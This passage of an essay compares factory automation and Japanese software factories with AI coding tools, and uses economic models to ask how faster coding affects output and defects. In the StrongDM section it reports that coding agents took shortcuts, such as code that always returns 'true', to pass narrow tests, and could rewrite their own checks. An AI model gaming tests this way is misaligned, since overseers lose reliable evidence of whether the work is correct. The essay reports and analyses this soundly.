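MacDuffie and Krafcik conclude that a plant needs lean production to use high levels of automation effectively, but their averages support a weaker claim. Among mass-production plants, the more automated ones had 25 fewer defects per 100 cars and saved 11 hours. Among lean plants, the differences were 24 defects and 13 hours. Automation was therefore associated with better results even in plants without lean production, and the gain was clearly larger in lean plants only as a percentage.

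Their case is stronger at the top of the range. Six plants with above-average productivity but below-average quality had automated about 32% of their production steps. The six best plants in the sample had automated only slightly more, 36%, but scored 82 out of 100 for lean production, against 35 for the other six. Automation alone could apparently make a plant fast without making its cars good. Across the whole sample, lean production was also more closely statistically associated with quality than automation was.

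All of these figures compare different plants at one time, so they can't show what happens when a given plant automates first and reorganises later. MacDuffie and Krafcik say that the best companies reorganised first, but they base this on visits to those companies. The table's row for lean, lightly automated plants is unreliable because there were very few of them. All six of the best plants belonged to Japanese companies, and critics suggested that the lean score merely identified Japanese plants. MacDuffie and Pil, in *The International Assembly Plant Study*, reply that they measured only practices that any plant could adopt, and left out Japanese customs such as lifetime employment. They also point to the variation within Japan, where in 1989 the best plant needed 13.2 hours per car and the worst 25.9, slightly more than the average American-owned plant in North America. They accept one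 criticism, that they could not properly adjust for how easy each car was to assemble.

Automating before a process was sound was therefore usually better than not automating, provided the machines worked, but these plants still did far worse than those that had both a sound process and automation. Hamtramck shows the added risk of using unproven machines. If software is similar, a team with weak testing and review could still benefit from an AI coding tool, but much less than a well-run team would.

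American plants later narrowed the gap. MacDuffie and Pil found in *Performance Findings of the International Assembly Plant Study* that defects at American-owned plants in North America fell from 86 to 63 per 100 cars between 1989 and 1993–94. Labour hours per car at these plants fell from 24.9 to 21.7, while hours at plants in Japan barely changed from about 16.5. Some companies had improved quality by spending more on inspection and repair at the end of the line, which MacDuffie and Pil expected to raise costs and limit later improvement. Quality got about 10% worse in a group of newer producers that included South Korea. MacDuffie and Pil blamed labour disputes there and a surge in demand that led companies to put volume first.

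### Robots and the quality of exports

Car plants are unusually well documented, and factories making toys or furniture may not follow the same pattern. DeStefano and Timmis (2021), in *Robots and Export Quality*, studied 16 manufacturing industries in 28 developed and 31 developing economies from 2000 to 2015. They expected robots to improve quality mainly by repeating tasks more accurately than people can, such as welding, cutting and assembling small electronic parts.

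Customs records list prices and quantities but not quality, so DeStefano and Timmis inferred it from what American importers bought. If two countries sell the same type of product at the same price and one sells far more, its version presumably has something that buyers prefer. The calculation, for each of 5,646 narrowly defined products, is:

log quality = (log quantity + σ × log price − the average of that sum for the product and year) ÷ (σ − 1)

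Here σ measures how readily buyers switch between countries' versions when prices change. Suppose σ is 5 and one country sells twice as much as another at the same price. Its quality score is then 2^¼, or about 1.19, times the other country's. If buyers switch more readily, the same difference in sales implies a smaller difference in quality.

A simple correlation between robots and this score could mislead, because an industry whose products are improving may also have more money for robots. DeStefano and Timmis therefore used an instrument, an outside factor that should affect quality only through robots, much as Atack and colleagues did for steam power. Multinational companies often press their suppliers to adopt similar methods, so the instrument was robot use among the industry's foreign customers, weighted by how much each customer country bought in 2000. DeStefano and Timmis excluded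 customers in the same region, which might share the same booms and slumps, and customers in North America, because the quality scores come from American imports. A 10% rise in robots among customers predicted a 7% rise among suppliers. The analysis then used only this predicted part of the rise to estimate the effect on quality.

On this estimate, 10% more robots raised export quality by 1.2% overall, 2.7% in developing economies and 0.4% in developed ones, though the estimate for developed economies is only weakly distinguishable from zero. If the relationship held for larger changes, doubling the number of robots would raise quality by about 20% in developing economies and 3% in developed ones. Developed economies may have made their gains earlier, since many of their factories had robots before 2000. In a simpler analysis without the instrument, their gains appeared only in the first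 five years of the period.

Quality improved most in products that started furthest behind the best in their category, in both rich and poor countries. Complex and newly exported products also seemed to improve more, but this was because many of them had started with low quality. More sophisticated robots were not always better. For cutting, mechanical robots mattered more in developing economies and laser robots in developed ones. Basic machines can be a large improvement on unskilled hand work, much as early spinning machines did more for ordinary yarn than for the finest muslin.

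The score can't distinguish better design from fewer defects, or either from the effect of a brand name. Helper and Henderson mention that nearly identical cars from the GM–Toyota venture sold for over 20% more with a Toyota badge than with a GM badge, and a method like this would count the badge as quality. The score is also relative, so it wouldn't change if every country's version of a product improved equally. The robot data count machines without regard to their price, and because they cover whole industries, they can't show whether the firms that bought robots were the ones that improved.

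The instrument also has a weakness, because customers who encourage suppliers to buy robots may train them, demand quality certificates or insist on better materials as well. DeStefano and Timmis cite evidence that multinationals do this, and it could explain some of the improvement credited to robots. They checked that future robot use among customers didn't predict present use among suppliers, but this doesn't rule out the problem. Prices rose along with quality scores in developing economies, which is reassuring because it would be odd if robots had only made the goods cheaper.

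An earlier working paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also linked robots to better exports. *Industrial robotics and product(ion) quality* found that high-income countries mostly improved the products they already sold, while emerging economies gained somewhat more by shifting towards different products. DeStefano and Timmis, by contrast, measured only improvements within products and found them strongest in developing economies. The OECD paper's broader product categories probably don't explain the disagreement. A shift from a cheap type of valve to a better one can count as an improvement within a broad category, so broad categories should have made improvements within products look larger.

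## Arguments over whether software can be industrialised

Programmers had compared their work with factory work for more than fifty years before AI coding tools appeared, and many of today's objections to the comparison are just as old. Some firms had also tried to run software development like a factory, and their results are the closest precedent for comparing AI coding tools with machinery.

### Standard parts and compilers

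At a NATO conference in October 1968, Doug McIlroy of Bell Telephone Laboratories said that hardware makers were industrialists and programmers were "crofters". He conceded in the published talk, *Mass Produced Software Components* (1969), that copying a program is trivial, but he wanted software to adopt the other techniques of mass production. Compilers, which translate code into instructions a computer can run, already served as machine tools of a sort. But nobody sold standard parts, so a team that needed a table for looking up names would build its own, as many teams had before.

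McIlroy's example was a routine that calculates the sine of an angle. Customers might want any of ten degrees of precision, two ways of representing numbers, five ranges of angles and three levels of protection against bad input, which makes 300 versions. A firm that wrote them one at a time would go broke, so he proposed generating them from a few adjustable models. He expected this to improve software, because people who could rely on tested components for the ordinary work would have more time for the critical parts.

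The audience had doubts. D'Agapeyeff thought small parts would cost too much to adapt to every user's machine. He preferred a clear description of the part, since coding it into his own system took very little time. Fraser had built a generator for file-handling software that could produce far more versions than anyone could test. Kolence said the real problem was "mass design".

Something like McIlroy's catalogue eventually appeared, though much of it is free. In *The rise of industrial software*, Chris Loy (2025) counts open-source components and the programs that install them among the ways software was industrialising long before AI.

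Compilers had a larger effect. Fred Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, reported that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity and with better reliability. A programmer can write that a total equals price times quantity, and the compiler decides where in the machine to keep each number, so the programmer no longer gets that wrong. The fivefold figure is a common opinion, not a measurement. Still, compilers are probably the best example of a programming tool that improved both speed and quality.

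### The first software factories

Hitachi applied the factory idea literally in 1969, when it opened a "software works" because it had too few skilled programmers and too many complaints about defects. Cusumano, who also studied Toyota, describes the results in *Shifting Economies* (1991). Hitachi first tried to build up a stock of reusable components, but failed because its staff didn't yet know how to write them. Managers then spent years standardising how teams designed, wrote and reviewed programs, and invested heavily in automated tools only in the late 1970s. MacDuffie and Krafcik reported that the best car makers also reorganised before automating.

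In 1970, over 72% of Hitachi's projects reached the quality assurance department late, compared with an average of about 12% from 1975 to 1985. User-reported defects per computer in service fell by 87% between 1978 and 1983–84.

Toshiba's factory, which opened in 1977, wrote control software for power stations and other industrial plants. Programmers had to add a certain number of reusable modules to a library each month, and project managers accepted productivity targets that they could meet only by reusing code.

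| Toshiba's software factory | Early figure | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered lines of code per person per month | 1,390 (1976) | over 3,100 |
| Share of delivered lines that came from existing software | 13% (1979) | 48% |
| Major faults found after final testing, per 1,000 lines | 7 to 20 | 0.05 to 0.2 |

The productivity figure counts reused lines as output. If reuse was also about 13% in 1976, each person wrote roughly 1,200 new lines a month then and 1,600 in 1985. That is a gain of about a third, while delivered lines more than doubled. Reuse also lowers the fault rate, since the old code has already been tested, but it can't explain most of a hundredfold fall, because even in 1985 about half the code was new. These are the company's own figures, with no comparison group, and the fault rate also depended on how much testing customers paid for.

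System Development Corporation, a Californian contractor, put about ten projects through its software factory between 1976 and 1978. Its managers said that all but one finished on time and within budget, with fewer defects than usual. The exception was a system for the Los Angeles police. The company's engineers didn't know that kind of work, and writing the specification took at least a year longer than planned, which left the factory's programmers idle. Project managers also preferred to keep control of the programming themselves, and the factory fell into disuse and closed.

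Comparisons between countries suggest that Japanese firms achieved unusually good conformance quality. In *A Quantitative Analysis of U.S. and Japanese Practice and Performance* (1990), Cusumano and Kemerer compared 24 American and 16 Japanese projects and concluded that the Japanese ones did at least as well on productivity and defects, though the sample was too small to establish more than that. A 2003 survey found a much larger gap. Customers of the median Japanese project reported 0.02 defects per 1,000 lines in the first year, against 0.40 for the median American one, according to *The Puzzle of Japanese Software*, a later column by Cusumano. Some of the gap may reflect the type of product. Custom systems made up 82% of Japanese software revenue in 2003, and a program with one customer has fewer people to find its faults than one with thousands.

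Japan's software factories produced code with very few faults, yet the country sold little software abroad apart from video games. Cusumano wondered whether a preoccupation with "zero defects" had discouraged the trial and error that new products need, though he admitted the cause was hard to establish.

### Brooks's limit

Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essence and accident. Essential work is deciding precisely what the program should do and how its parts fit together. Accidental work is expressing those decisions in a form that a computer accepts. If accidental work takes a share *a* of a project's time and a tool makes it *s* times faster, the project takes this fraction of its old time:

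(1 − a) + a ÷ s

If accidental work is half the total, a tool that makes it ten times faster cuts the project to 55% of its original length, and one that makes it instant cuts the project only to 50%. Productivity could rise tenfold only if accidental work were more than nine-tenths of the total, which Brooks doubted. He therefore predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

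A web edition of Brooks's essay carries a reply by Brad Cox, who founded a company based on his disagreement with it. Cox thought software lacked the markets that improve tangible goods, and that markets in components could lower its prices and raise its performance in the same way. Their views overlapped, as Brooks also recommended buying software wherever possible and had proposed a marketplace for modules.

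Brooks dismissed artificial intelligence because he thought the hard part of programming was "deciding what to say, not saying it". He was writing about systems that followed rules collected from human experts. Current agents can also propose designs, choose algorithms and write tests, all of which he counted as essential work, so his limit doesn't apply to them as it does to a better programming language.

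Part of Brooks's argument still holds. He believed that clients can't say exactly what they want until they have tried versions of it, and that mistakes about what they want are the hardest to correct later. The Los Angeles police project fits this well. But his remedy was to build rough prototypes early, and AI tools make prototypes easy to build. A tool that only wrote code faster could therefore help with the essential work, provided that someone shows the prototypes to customers and listens to their responses.

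### Source code as a design

Jack Reeves (1992) argues in *What Is Software Design?* that all programming is design. In other fields, engineers give their finished design documents to a manufacturing team, which can make any number of copies without consulting them. Reeves holds that the only equivalent document in software is the source code, the text that programmers write. The compiler does the manufacturing, in minutes and for almost nothing. On this view, programmers test to check a design, much as bridge engineers use wind tunnels, but building and running the real program is cheaper than making a model.

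Reeves's best evidence is the amount of rework. No manufacturer would tolerate a rework rate of over 100%, but programmers routinely revise or rewrite even small pieces of code during testing. Designers also revise and rewrite their drafts, and people don't treat this as a sign of incompetence.

If Reeves is right, an AI coding tool belongs in the design office, and the spinning mule is the wrong comparison.

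Some programmers reject the premise that source code is the design. In *The Source Code Is The Design*, an online discussion of Reeves's essay, Walden Mathews doubted that any one of a project's loosely connected documents was the design, and saw no practical reason to stop calling the code a product. Even if the premise is right, industrial methods may still apply, since manufacturers have industrialised parts of design. Cusumano describes firms that filed their engineering drawings under codes so that engineers could find an old design instead of starting again. Chipmakers mass-produced chips with standard rows of transistors and used automated tools to design the connections for each customer.

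The disagreement, then, is about how much design work recurs from one project to the next. Programmers may be poor judges of this. At the 1968 conference, Alan Perlis joked that every specialist thinks all software except his own is simple and easy to standardise.

AI tools might also change which document is the design. If a person describes a program in English and an agent writes the code, perhaps the description is now the design and the code is the product. To pass Reeves's test, the description would have to be complete enough for the agent to build from it without further help from its author. A request for a button that pauses uploads usually fails this test, because it leaves open what should happen to a half-uploaded file. The agent will decide this itself, and its choice may not be what the customer would have wanted.

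### A tool that can give different answers

A spinning mule repeated the same motion, and a compiler normally turns the same code into the same program. A language model can answer the same request with two different programs, because it usually picks each piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates. One reader of Cal Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* (2026), who has programmed for over four decades, sees this as a break with every earlier tool. In this reader's view, those tools were deterministic and carried out what other programmers had worked out and understood, while a model extrapolates from a mass of good and bad code.

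The difference matters less than it would in a factory. Every packet a machine fills goes to a customer, whereas a software team can discard all but one draft and copy that one perfectly. Variation can even help, since a team can ask for five versions and keep the best, if it has some way to tell which is best. Human programmers also vary, and a perfectly repeatable tool could make the same mistake every time.

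Repeatability affects how much checking people must do. Hardly anyone reads a compiler's output, because compilers follow fixed rules and so rarely make mistakes. A good result from a model on one request is weaker evidence that the next will be good. If each change independently has a 1% chance of containing a serious fault that nobody notices, the chance of at least one such fault in 100 changes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The same arithmetic applies to human programmers, but they make fewer changes in a week.

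Perfect copying also carries a risk that factories don't have to the same degree. If a machine fills 32% of packets wrongly, about two-thirds of customers still get a good one, but if a backup program deletes files whenever the disk is full, every copy has the fault. A firm can limit the damage by sending a new version to a few users first, and it can distribute a fix as easily as the faulty version, though the fix doesn't restore deleted files.

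### Tests, types and proofs as gauges

The best reply to worries about variation is that software has its own versions of the armouries' gauges. An automated test covers only the cases that someone thought of. A type checker checks code without running it and rejects certain mismatches, such as multiplying a name by a date. It covers every possible run, but only for that sort of error. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification for all permitted inputs.

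These gauges work on any code, whether a person or a model wrote it. Once built, they cost little to reuse, so a team can run them on every change, while nineteenth-century factories had to pay an inspector to check each batch.

Brooks's main reservation about proofs was that even a perfect one only shows that a program meets its specification, and getting the specification right is the hardest part of the work. This applies to all three kinds of check. He also thought that proofs took too much labour to be practical for most programs, but this objection weakens as models get better at writing them. Reeves expected programmers to go on building and testing even if proofs became automatic, because running a program is also how they improve its design.

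An AI agent that can edit a project's code can often edit its tests as well. The armouries didn't have this problem, because a milling machine couldn't alter the gauge used to check its parts.

### Cheap code and disposable software

Loy accepts the comparison with industry and expects quality to suffer. He argues that industrial systems create pressure toward "excess, low quality goods", because once production is cheap, junk brings the most volume and profit. His examples are paperback genre fiction and ultraprocessed food. He predicts "disposable" software, which people make without expecting to maintain, own or understand it for long. He also cites the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it. By analogy, he argues, cheaper programming will produce far more software, including far more bad software. Loy compares the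 resulting upkeep to pollution and asks who will maintain software that nobody owns.

The stocking trade supports Loy's argument, but he has picked industries that suit it. Industrialisation made cars better, because a manufacturer that sells a million cars can spread the cost of test tracks and precise tooling over all of them. No craftsman could afford to check one car so thoroughly. Even in Loy's own examples, low quality isn't always a loss. A script that renames a folder of photographs once doesn't need to be maintainable, and the alternative was probably to rename them by hand. Low quality does harm when people start to depend on a program that its maker thought of as disposable, or when the program handles other people's data.

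Software had the economics of mass production before AI, because any number of users could share the cost of writing and testing a program. Brooks wrote that in 1960 the owner of a $2 million computer might pay $250,000 for a payroll program that fitted the firm's own procedures. By 1986, the buyer of a $50,000 office machine could not afford one, so firms bought standard packages instead and changed their procedures to match.

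Cheap code could reverse that shift. A small firm might get a payroll program that fits its own rules, which would clearly improve design quality. But a program with one customer has no others to share the cost of testing or report faults, so conformance quality could fall. A hybrid may do better than either, with widely used components for the risky calculations and a thin layer of new code to adapt them to the firm.

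Lower costs can also make more checking affordable, including some checks that were previously too expensive to consider. Cheap steel gave railways better rails in the same way. The clearest example in software comes from a company that tried to do without human programmers.

### The software factories of 2026

StrongDM sells software that controls who has access to a company's computer systems. In July 2025 three of its staff, led by the chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, began an experiment in writing no code by hand. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the resulting method. People write specifications and descriptions of how customers will use the product, and agents do the rest. The rules forbid people to write or review code.

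The team didn't get far until it added tests, and then the agents took shortcuts. Code that always returns "true" will pass a narrow test without doing anything useful. So the team wrote "scenarios", accounts of a user's whole task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the project's code so that the agents couldn't rewrite the checks or write code to fit them. Machine-learning researchers similarly hold back some data to test a model on examples it hasn't seen.

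The team also replaced a simple pass or fail with "satisfaction", the share of all observed runs through the scenarios that a language model judges likely to satisfy the user. This resembles Shewhart's repeated samples more than an armourer's gauge. Like any average, it can hide the failures that matter most. A product that controls access could score 97% and still fail every time an administrator tries to lock out a former employee.

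To run scenarios on a large scale, the team had agents build working imitations of six services that its product connects to, including Slack and Google Docs. Engineers had long wanted such copies, but making them had never been worth the cost. The team can now run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, adds in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the agents worked from the services' public documentation and aimed for full compatibility with the widely used code libraries that connect to them. He was impressed by the imitations but uneasy about the price. McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI use, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month.

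StrongDM also released one program as three files of detailed specification, with no code, for users to give to their own agents. This is very close to what d'Agapeyeff asked for in 1968.

Critics doubt that agents can inspect the work of other agents. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that a test is useful because the tester brings different assumptions from the builder, and that this difference shrinks when similar models do both jobs. Hidden scenarios stop agents from copying the answers, but they don't help if the builder and the judge misunderstand a scenario in the same way. The essay also points out that sellers of such software still use the liability disclaimers of the 1990s, and that after a failure nobody may know how the code works. Having people write the scenarios reduces the risk of shared misunderstandings, but it doesn't ensure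 that anyone understands the code.

Hitachi and Toshiba both published figures showing how their defects changed over several years. McCarthy gives no such figures, so his account shows that three people could build working systems this way, but not that the systems had fewer faults than reviewed code. His factory also lacks one safeguard of the lean car plants, where any worker who saw a flaw could stop the line. Nobody watches the code in his factory, so the scenarios have to catch every flaw.

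### The case for craft

Some programmers object to the factory model because of how it changes their work. *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?*, on Vivek Haldar's blog, discusses a New York Times report in which three Amazon engineers said managers had raised output goals, become stricter about deadlines and pressed them to use AI. Some compared their jobs to those in the company's warehouses. Haldar connects this with Taylorism, the management doctrine that firms should measure all work and separate the people who plan it from those who do it.

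Industrial methods don't always separate planning from execution. At NUMMI, the reopened car plant in California, line workers wrote and revised their own instructions. StrongDM's engineers still plan the work but have agents carry it out. They are better off than an Amazon engineer with a higher quota and less time to think.

Defenders of coding as a craft also link it to quality, arguing that people understand code by writing it. Newport heard from a senior engineer who at first estimated that Claude Code had cut a week's task to two days. Features he produced with it later crashed his company's product twice, and his boss threatened to fire him if it happened again. He now writes most code himself and leaves the tedious jobs to AI, much as William Morris thought machines should be used. He thinks reading someone else's code is so hard that people under pressure to go faster skip it.

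Other readers of Newport's post disagreed, perhaps partly because they worked on different kinds of projects. A programmer who works on complicated reinsurance software had to redo most of the tasks he gave to an agent. Another, who mostly starts new projects and has one company's model review another's work, said everything was running well. These are volunteered anecdotes, and people who had bad experiences had more reason to write in.

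One comment describes a problem that would not show up in any count of defects. An engineer who had recently returned from management used an agent to fix a difficult bug and spent several days reviewing the result, which easily passed a strict code review. When his manager asked him the following week how the fix worked, he could barely explain it.

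## Models of how faster coding affects output and defects

Brooks's formula for the limits of a programming tool is a version of Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can use them. The same arithmetic applies to any job in which one part gets faster and the rest doesn't. Economists have more general models of such jobs, and several economists applied them to software in 2026.

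### Amdahl's law

Suppose writing code is 30% of the work on a feature and a tool makes it three times as fast. The total time falls to 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 3 = 0.8 of what it was, so output rises by 25% (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). If coding took no time at all, output would rise by 43%.

A developer who spends ten hours on each feature, three of them coding, finishes four features in a 40-hour week. If an AI tool cuts the coding to one hour, each feature takes eight hours and the developer finishes five. Planning, testing and other work then take 35 hours instead of 28, which uses all seven hours saved on coding. If a colleague with no spare time does that other work, the team still finishes four.

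Factories faced the same limit. Charles Babbage, in *The Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), describes a Navy Board order for 2,000 iron tanks, each with 1,680 rivet holes. Punching the holes by hand cost seven shillings a tank, and the engineer Henry Maudslay made tools that cut this to ninepence. Since punching had been only about 2% of the £17 price, even eliminating that cost would hardly have changed the price. The price fell to £15, so most of the reduction must have had other causes, probably including the size of the order.

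A blogger who reviewed Demirer and colleagues used Amdahl's law to estimate what share of the job AI tools speed up, treating the rise in commits as the speed-up in coding and the rise in releases as the overall speed-up. The share was about 35% for autocomplete tools and for both kinds of agent, which would limit the gain in releases to a little over 50% however fast the tools became. He found 35% believable because developers tend to say they spend 20 to 40% of their week writing code. But the estimate for autocomplete tools drops to about 13% when coding speed is measured by lines of code instead of commits.

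### When extra code can't replace review

In Amdahl's law every feature needs its seven hours of other work. Real teams have some choice. They can review less carefully when there is a lot of code, or write several versions and spend less time planning. The constant-elasticity production function allows for this:

output = [w × code^ρ + (1 − w) × review^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here w is the weight on code, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is very large, extra code can make up for missing review. When σ is close to zero, the team needs code and review in fixed proportions, as a car needs one chassis and four wheels.

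In this example, code and review have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so ρ is −3. Before the tool arrives, the team has one unit of each, and output is 1. If the tool triples code while review stays fixed, the sum in the brackets is 0.5 × 3⁻³ + 0.5, or about 0.519. Raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.24, so output rises by about 24%. With unlimited code, the first term falls to zero and output is 0.5 to the power −1/3, or 1.26. Going from triple the code to an unlimited amount therefore adds about two percentage points.

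More review would help far more. If the team triples its code and increases review time by 50%, output rises by 82%. The elasticity matters just as much. If σ were 1, tripling code with fixed review would raise output by 73%, and output would have no upper limit as code increased.

The equal weights are only illustrative. Demirer and colleagues found that an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of about 0.75 on code fit their data best. Their model has six stages, in which lines of code make up files, files make up commits, and so on through pull requests and projects to releases. At each stage after the first, the formula combines the previous stage's output with the effort that people or tools add. The table shows how tripling the amount of code affects each stage when nothing else changes.

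| Stage | Gain with weight 0.5 | Gain with weight 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 200% | 200% |
| Files | 24% | 53% |
| Commits | 10% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 4% | 19% |
| Projects | 2% | 13% |
| Releases | 1% | 9% |

Most of the loss comes early, which is typical when σ is below 1. The stage at which a tool enters also matters. With the weight of 0.75, a tool that triples lines of code raises releases by 9%, but one that doubles pull requests raises them by 25%, because its gain passes through only two more stages. By this reasoning, an autonomous agent that prepares whole pull requests should increase releases more than an autocomplete tool, even if it writes no more code.

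In the model, an agent's work counts only to the extent that someone reviews it. The model also holds people's effort at the later stages constant, which Demirer and colleagues call a significant simplification. In practice, developers would move some of their saved time to review, and the gains would be larger than those in the table. They would be larger still if software could do part of the reviewing reliably, as StrongDM hopes its scenarios will.

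### The O-ring model

Demirer and colleagues connect their result to economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer focused more on how well people do each task than on how much they do. In his model, a product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so doing more of the other tasks can't make up for one botched task.

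Suppose a change to a program has to pass through five steps, and people do each one properly 95% of the time. All five go well 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. If a faster tool lowers one step to 80%, the figure falls to 65%. Because the probabilities multiply, teams that do the other steps well gain more from improving a weak one. Raising it from 80% to 95% adds 12 percentage points when the other four steps are at 95%, but only 6 when they are at 80%.

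The same logic applies to agents that do several steps in a row. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps that a firm can give to people or to AI, including unbroken "chains" of AI steps. It concludes that better AI raises productivity unevenly, and O-ring arithmetic helps to explain why. A chain of ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds as a whole only 35% of the time, so someone has to check almost every step. At 99% per step, the whole chain succeeds 90% of the time, and one check at the end may be enough. The paper also shows that a firm may do best to let AI take a step that a person does better, because handing work to a person and back adds to its costs.

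### Counting the defects that escape

These models give output, and a little more arithmetic gives defects:

escaped defects = changes × share that are faulty × share of faults missed

Suppose a team makes 100 changes, 10% are faulty, and tests and review catch 60% of the faults. Then 4 faults reach users. Suppose an AI tool then raises the number of changes by 23%, to 123. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) estimates that increase in pull requests for firms that adopted agents. If the fault rate stays at 10% and overloaded reviewers catch only half the faults, about 6 reach users. If the team uses the tool to write better tests and catches 80%, about 2.5 do.

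"Fewer defects" can mean fewer per change, per useful feature or in total, and the same result can look good on one measure and bad on another. In the table, the team delivers 50 useful features before it has the tool and 54 afterwards. These two figures are invented, but the number of features may well grow more slowly than the number of changes.

| Case | Changes | Escaped defects | Per 100 changes | Per 100 useful features |
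|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool, 60% caught | 100 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| With the tool, 60% caught | 123 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| With the tool, 50% caught | 123 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 11.4 |
| With the tool, 80% caught | 123 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 |

If the team uses the tool but catches the same share of faults as before, each change is as safe as it was, but users meet more defects and get fewer features per defect. To keep total defects at 4, the team would have to catch over 67% of faults. Defects per change is the right measure for deciding whether to trust the next change. Total defects matter more to someone on call for failures, and defects per useful feature comes closest to measuring value for money.

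An AI tool can also change the fault rate. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI affects both the quality of drafts and how fast people produce them, and together these effects can make review the bottleneck. For example, a reviewer who has ten hours a week and needs half an hour for each change can approve 20 changes. If the tool's drafts are harder to follow and each takes 40 minutes, the reviewer can approve only 15, and the team will ship less than before however many drafts arrive. If the drafts are cleaner and take 20 minutes, the limit rises to 30. Chen and Stratton find that review times increased at firms that adopted agents, which is closer to the case where drafts take longer to review.

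A lower fault rate doesn't necessarily make code easier to review, because the remaining faults may be harder to see. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) compared agents with chatbots on statistical programming. The agents removed almost all the "loud" failures, in which the script didn't run or left out some of the results, but only about half of the silent ones, in which it ran and gave a wrong value. If a chatbot's scripts had ten failures of each kind, an agent's would have about five in total, nearly all silent. A reviewer who relied on error messages would catch half of the chatbot's failures and almost none of the agent's.

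### Queues and tired reviewers

The share of faults that reviewers catch probably depends on how busy they are, and escaped faults make them busier. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) study this in *Queue & AI* using the mathematics of waiting lines. In their model, a team handles tasks one at a time. The AI tool drafts a solution in almost no time and a person checks it, but some errors get through and come back later as repairs. The tool reduces the team's workload only if the review time plus the average repair time is less than the time needed to do the task by hand, however fast the draft arrives.

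In their main example, a task takes about an hour by hand. With the tool, review takes half an hour, and 15% of drafts need a later repair that averages about two hours and twenty minutes. The average task then takes 51 minutes, so the tool saves time. But most tasks are now short and a few are very long, and tasks queued behind a long repair have to wait. If tasks arrive at half the rate the team could handle by hand, the average wait before work starts on a task rises from 33 minutes to 42. The tool shortens the average wait only when tasks arrive at more than about 76% of the team's manual capacity. At 90%, the wait falls from about five hours to about three.

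Bartolucci and Vivo also work out which drafts a sensible reviewer would check. Checking one draft delays the others, so the reviewer skips any draft whose chance of error is too low to justify the delay. A longer queue means each check delays more drafts, which raises that threshold. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the reviewer goes from skipping drafts with less than an 11% chance of error to skipping those with less than 33%. This result doesn't depend on laziness or misplaced trust in machines, though both could make the problem worse.

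Bartolucci and Vivo chose these numbers to illustrate the model, and a real team isn't a single queue. Firms could still test the condition on their own records. One participant interviewed for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) said that reviewing AI-written code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. Using AI can still save time if writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long as generating it, and if few errors come back to be fixed.

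### What buyers pay to check

Buyers also have to check quality. In *On the Influence of Verification on Price*, a chapter of his 1832 book, Babbage wrote that an article costs its buyer the price plus "the cost of verifying" that it is as good as promised. Anyone could judge loaf sugar almost at a glance, so its price was much the same everywhere and grocers made little on it. Tea was hard to judge and easy to adulterate, and its price varied widely. The government normally found it cheaper to buy goods than to make them, but it built its own flour mills at Deptford because testing every sack of purchased flour would have cost more.

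Some of his cases are frauds that cheap processing made possible. Dealers "doctored" old clover seed with sulphur fumes or dye to make it look fresh, which raised its price by 5 to 25 shillings a hundredweight. One witness found that barely one doctored grain in a hundred grew, compared with 80 or 90 of good seed. Farmers couldn't tell the difference, so many bought less clover seed, and others paid extra to dealers they trusted. Nottingham makers sold a lace that looked sound but came apart in the wash, and towns that discovered this stopped ordering Nottingham lace of any quality.

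Babbage thought competition could make matters worse because many buyers overrate their own judgement and go to the cheapest dealer. The honest dealer then has fewer customers to share the cost of his skill and must charge more.

His argument can help predict when cheaper production will lower the quality that sellers choose. Suppose a careful firm spends $100,000 writing a program and $30,000 testing it, while a rival skips the testing. The rival's costs are 23% lower. If AI tools cut the cost of writing to $20,000 for both firms and testing still costs $30,000, the rival's costs are 60% lower. Buyers who can't tell the programs apart then have a much stronger reason to choose the untested one, and the careful firm is under more pressure to test less. But if testing also falls to $5,000, the rival's costs are only 20% lower, a slightly smaller gap than at the start. Quality is therefore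 most at risk when writing gets cheaper much faster than checking and buyers can't see the difference. Refunds, legal liability and repeat business help because they make the seller pay for faults that buyers discover later.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same gap for the whole economy. It defines two shares of tasks: those that AI agents can do for less than a person's wage, and those whose results people can check within a "verification budget", the most that anyone would pay to be sure of them. If a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, a firm has to leave it to people or accept unchecked work. Cheaper agents increase the share of tasks that can be automated but don't make the results easier to check.

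Babbage's remedy was to put the worker's name on the work, so that the worker would get the credit or blame and buyers would have less to verify. Git records a name with every commit, though this is less of a safeguard if the person named hasn't read the code.

Books offer an early test because they have also become easier to publish. Demirer and colleagues cite research by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality declined. The average can fall because more weak books are published, even if established authors take as much care as before. Readers can also look at a few pages before buying a book, whereas a firm that buys a payroll program may not learn for a year whether it handles an unusual tax case correctly.

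## Randomised trials of coding speed

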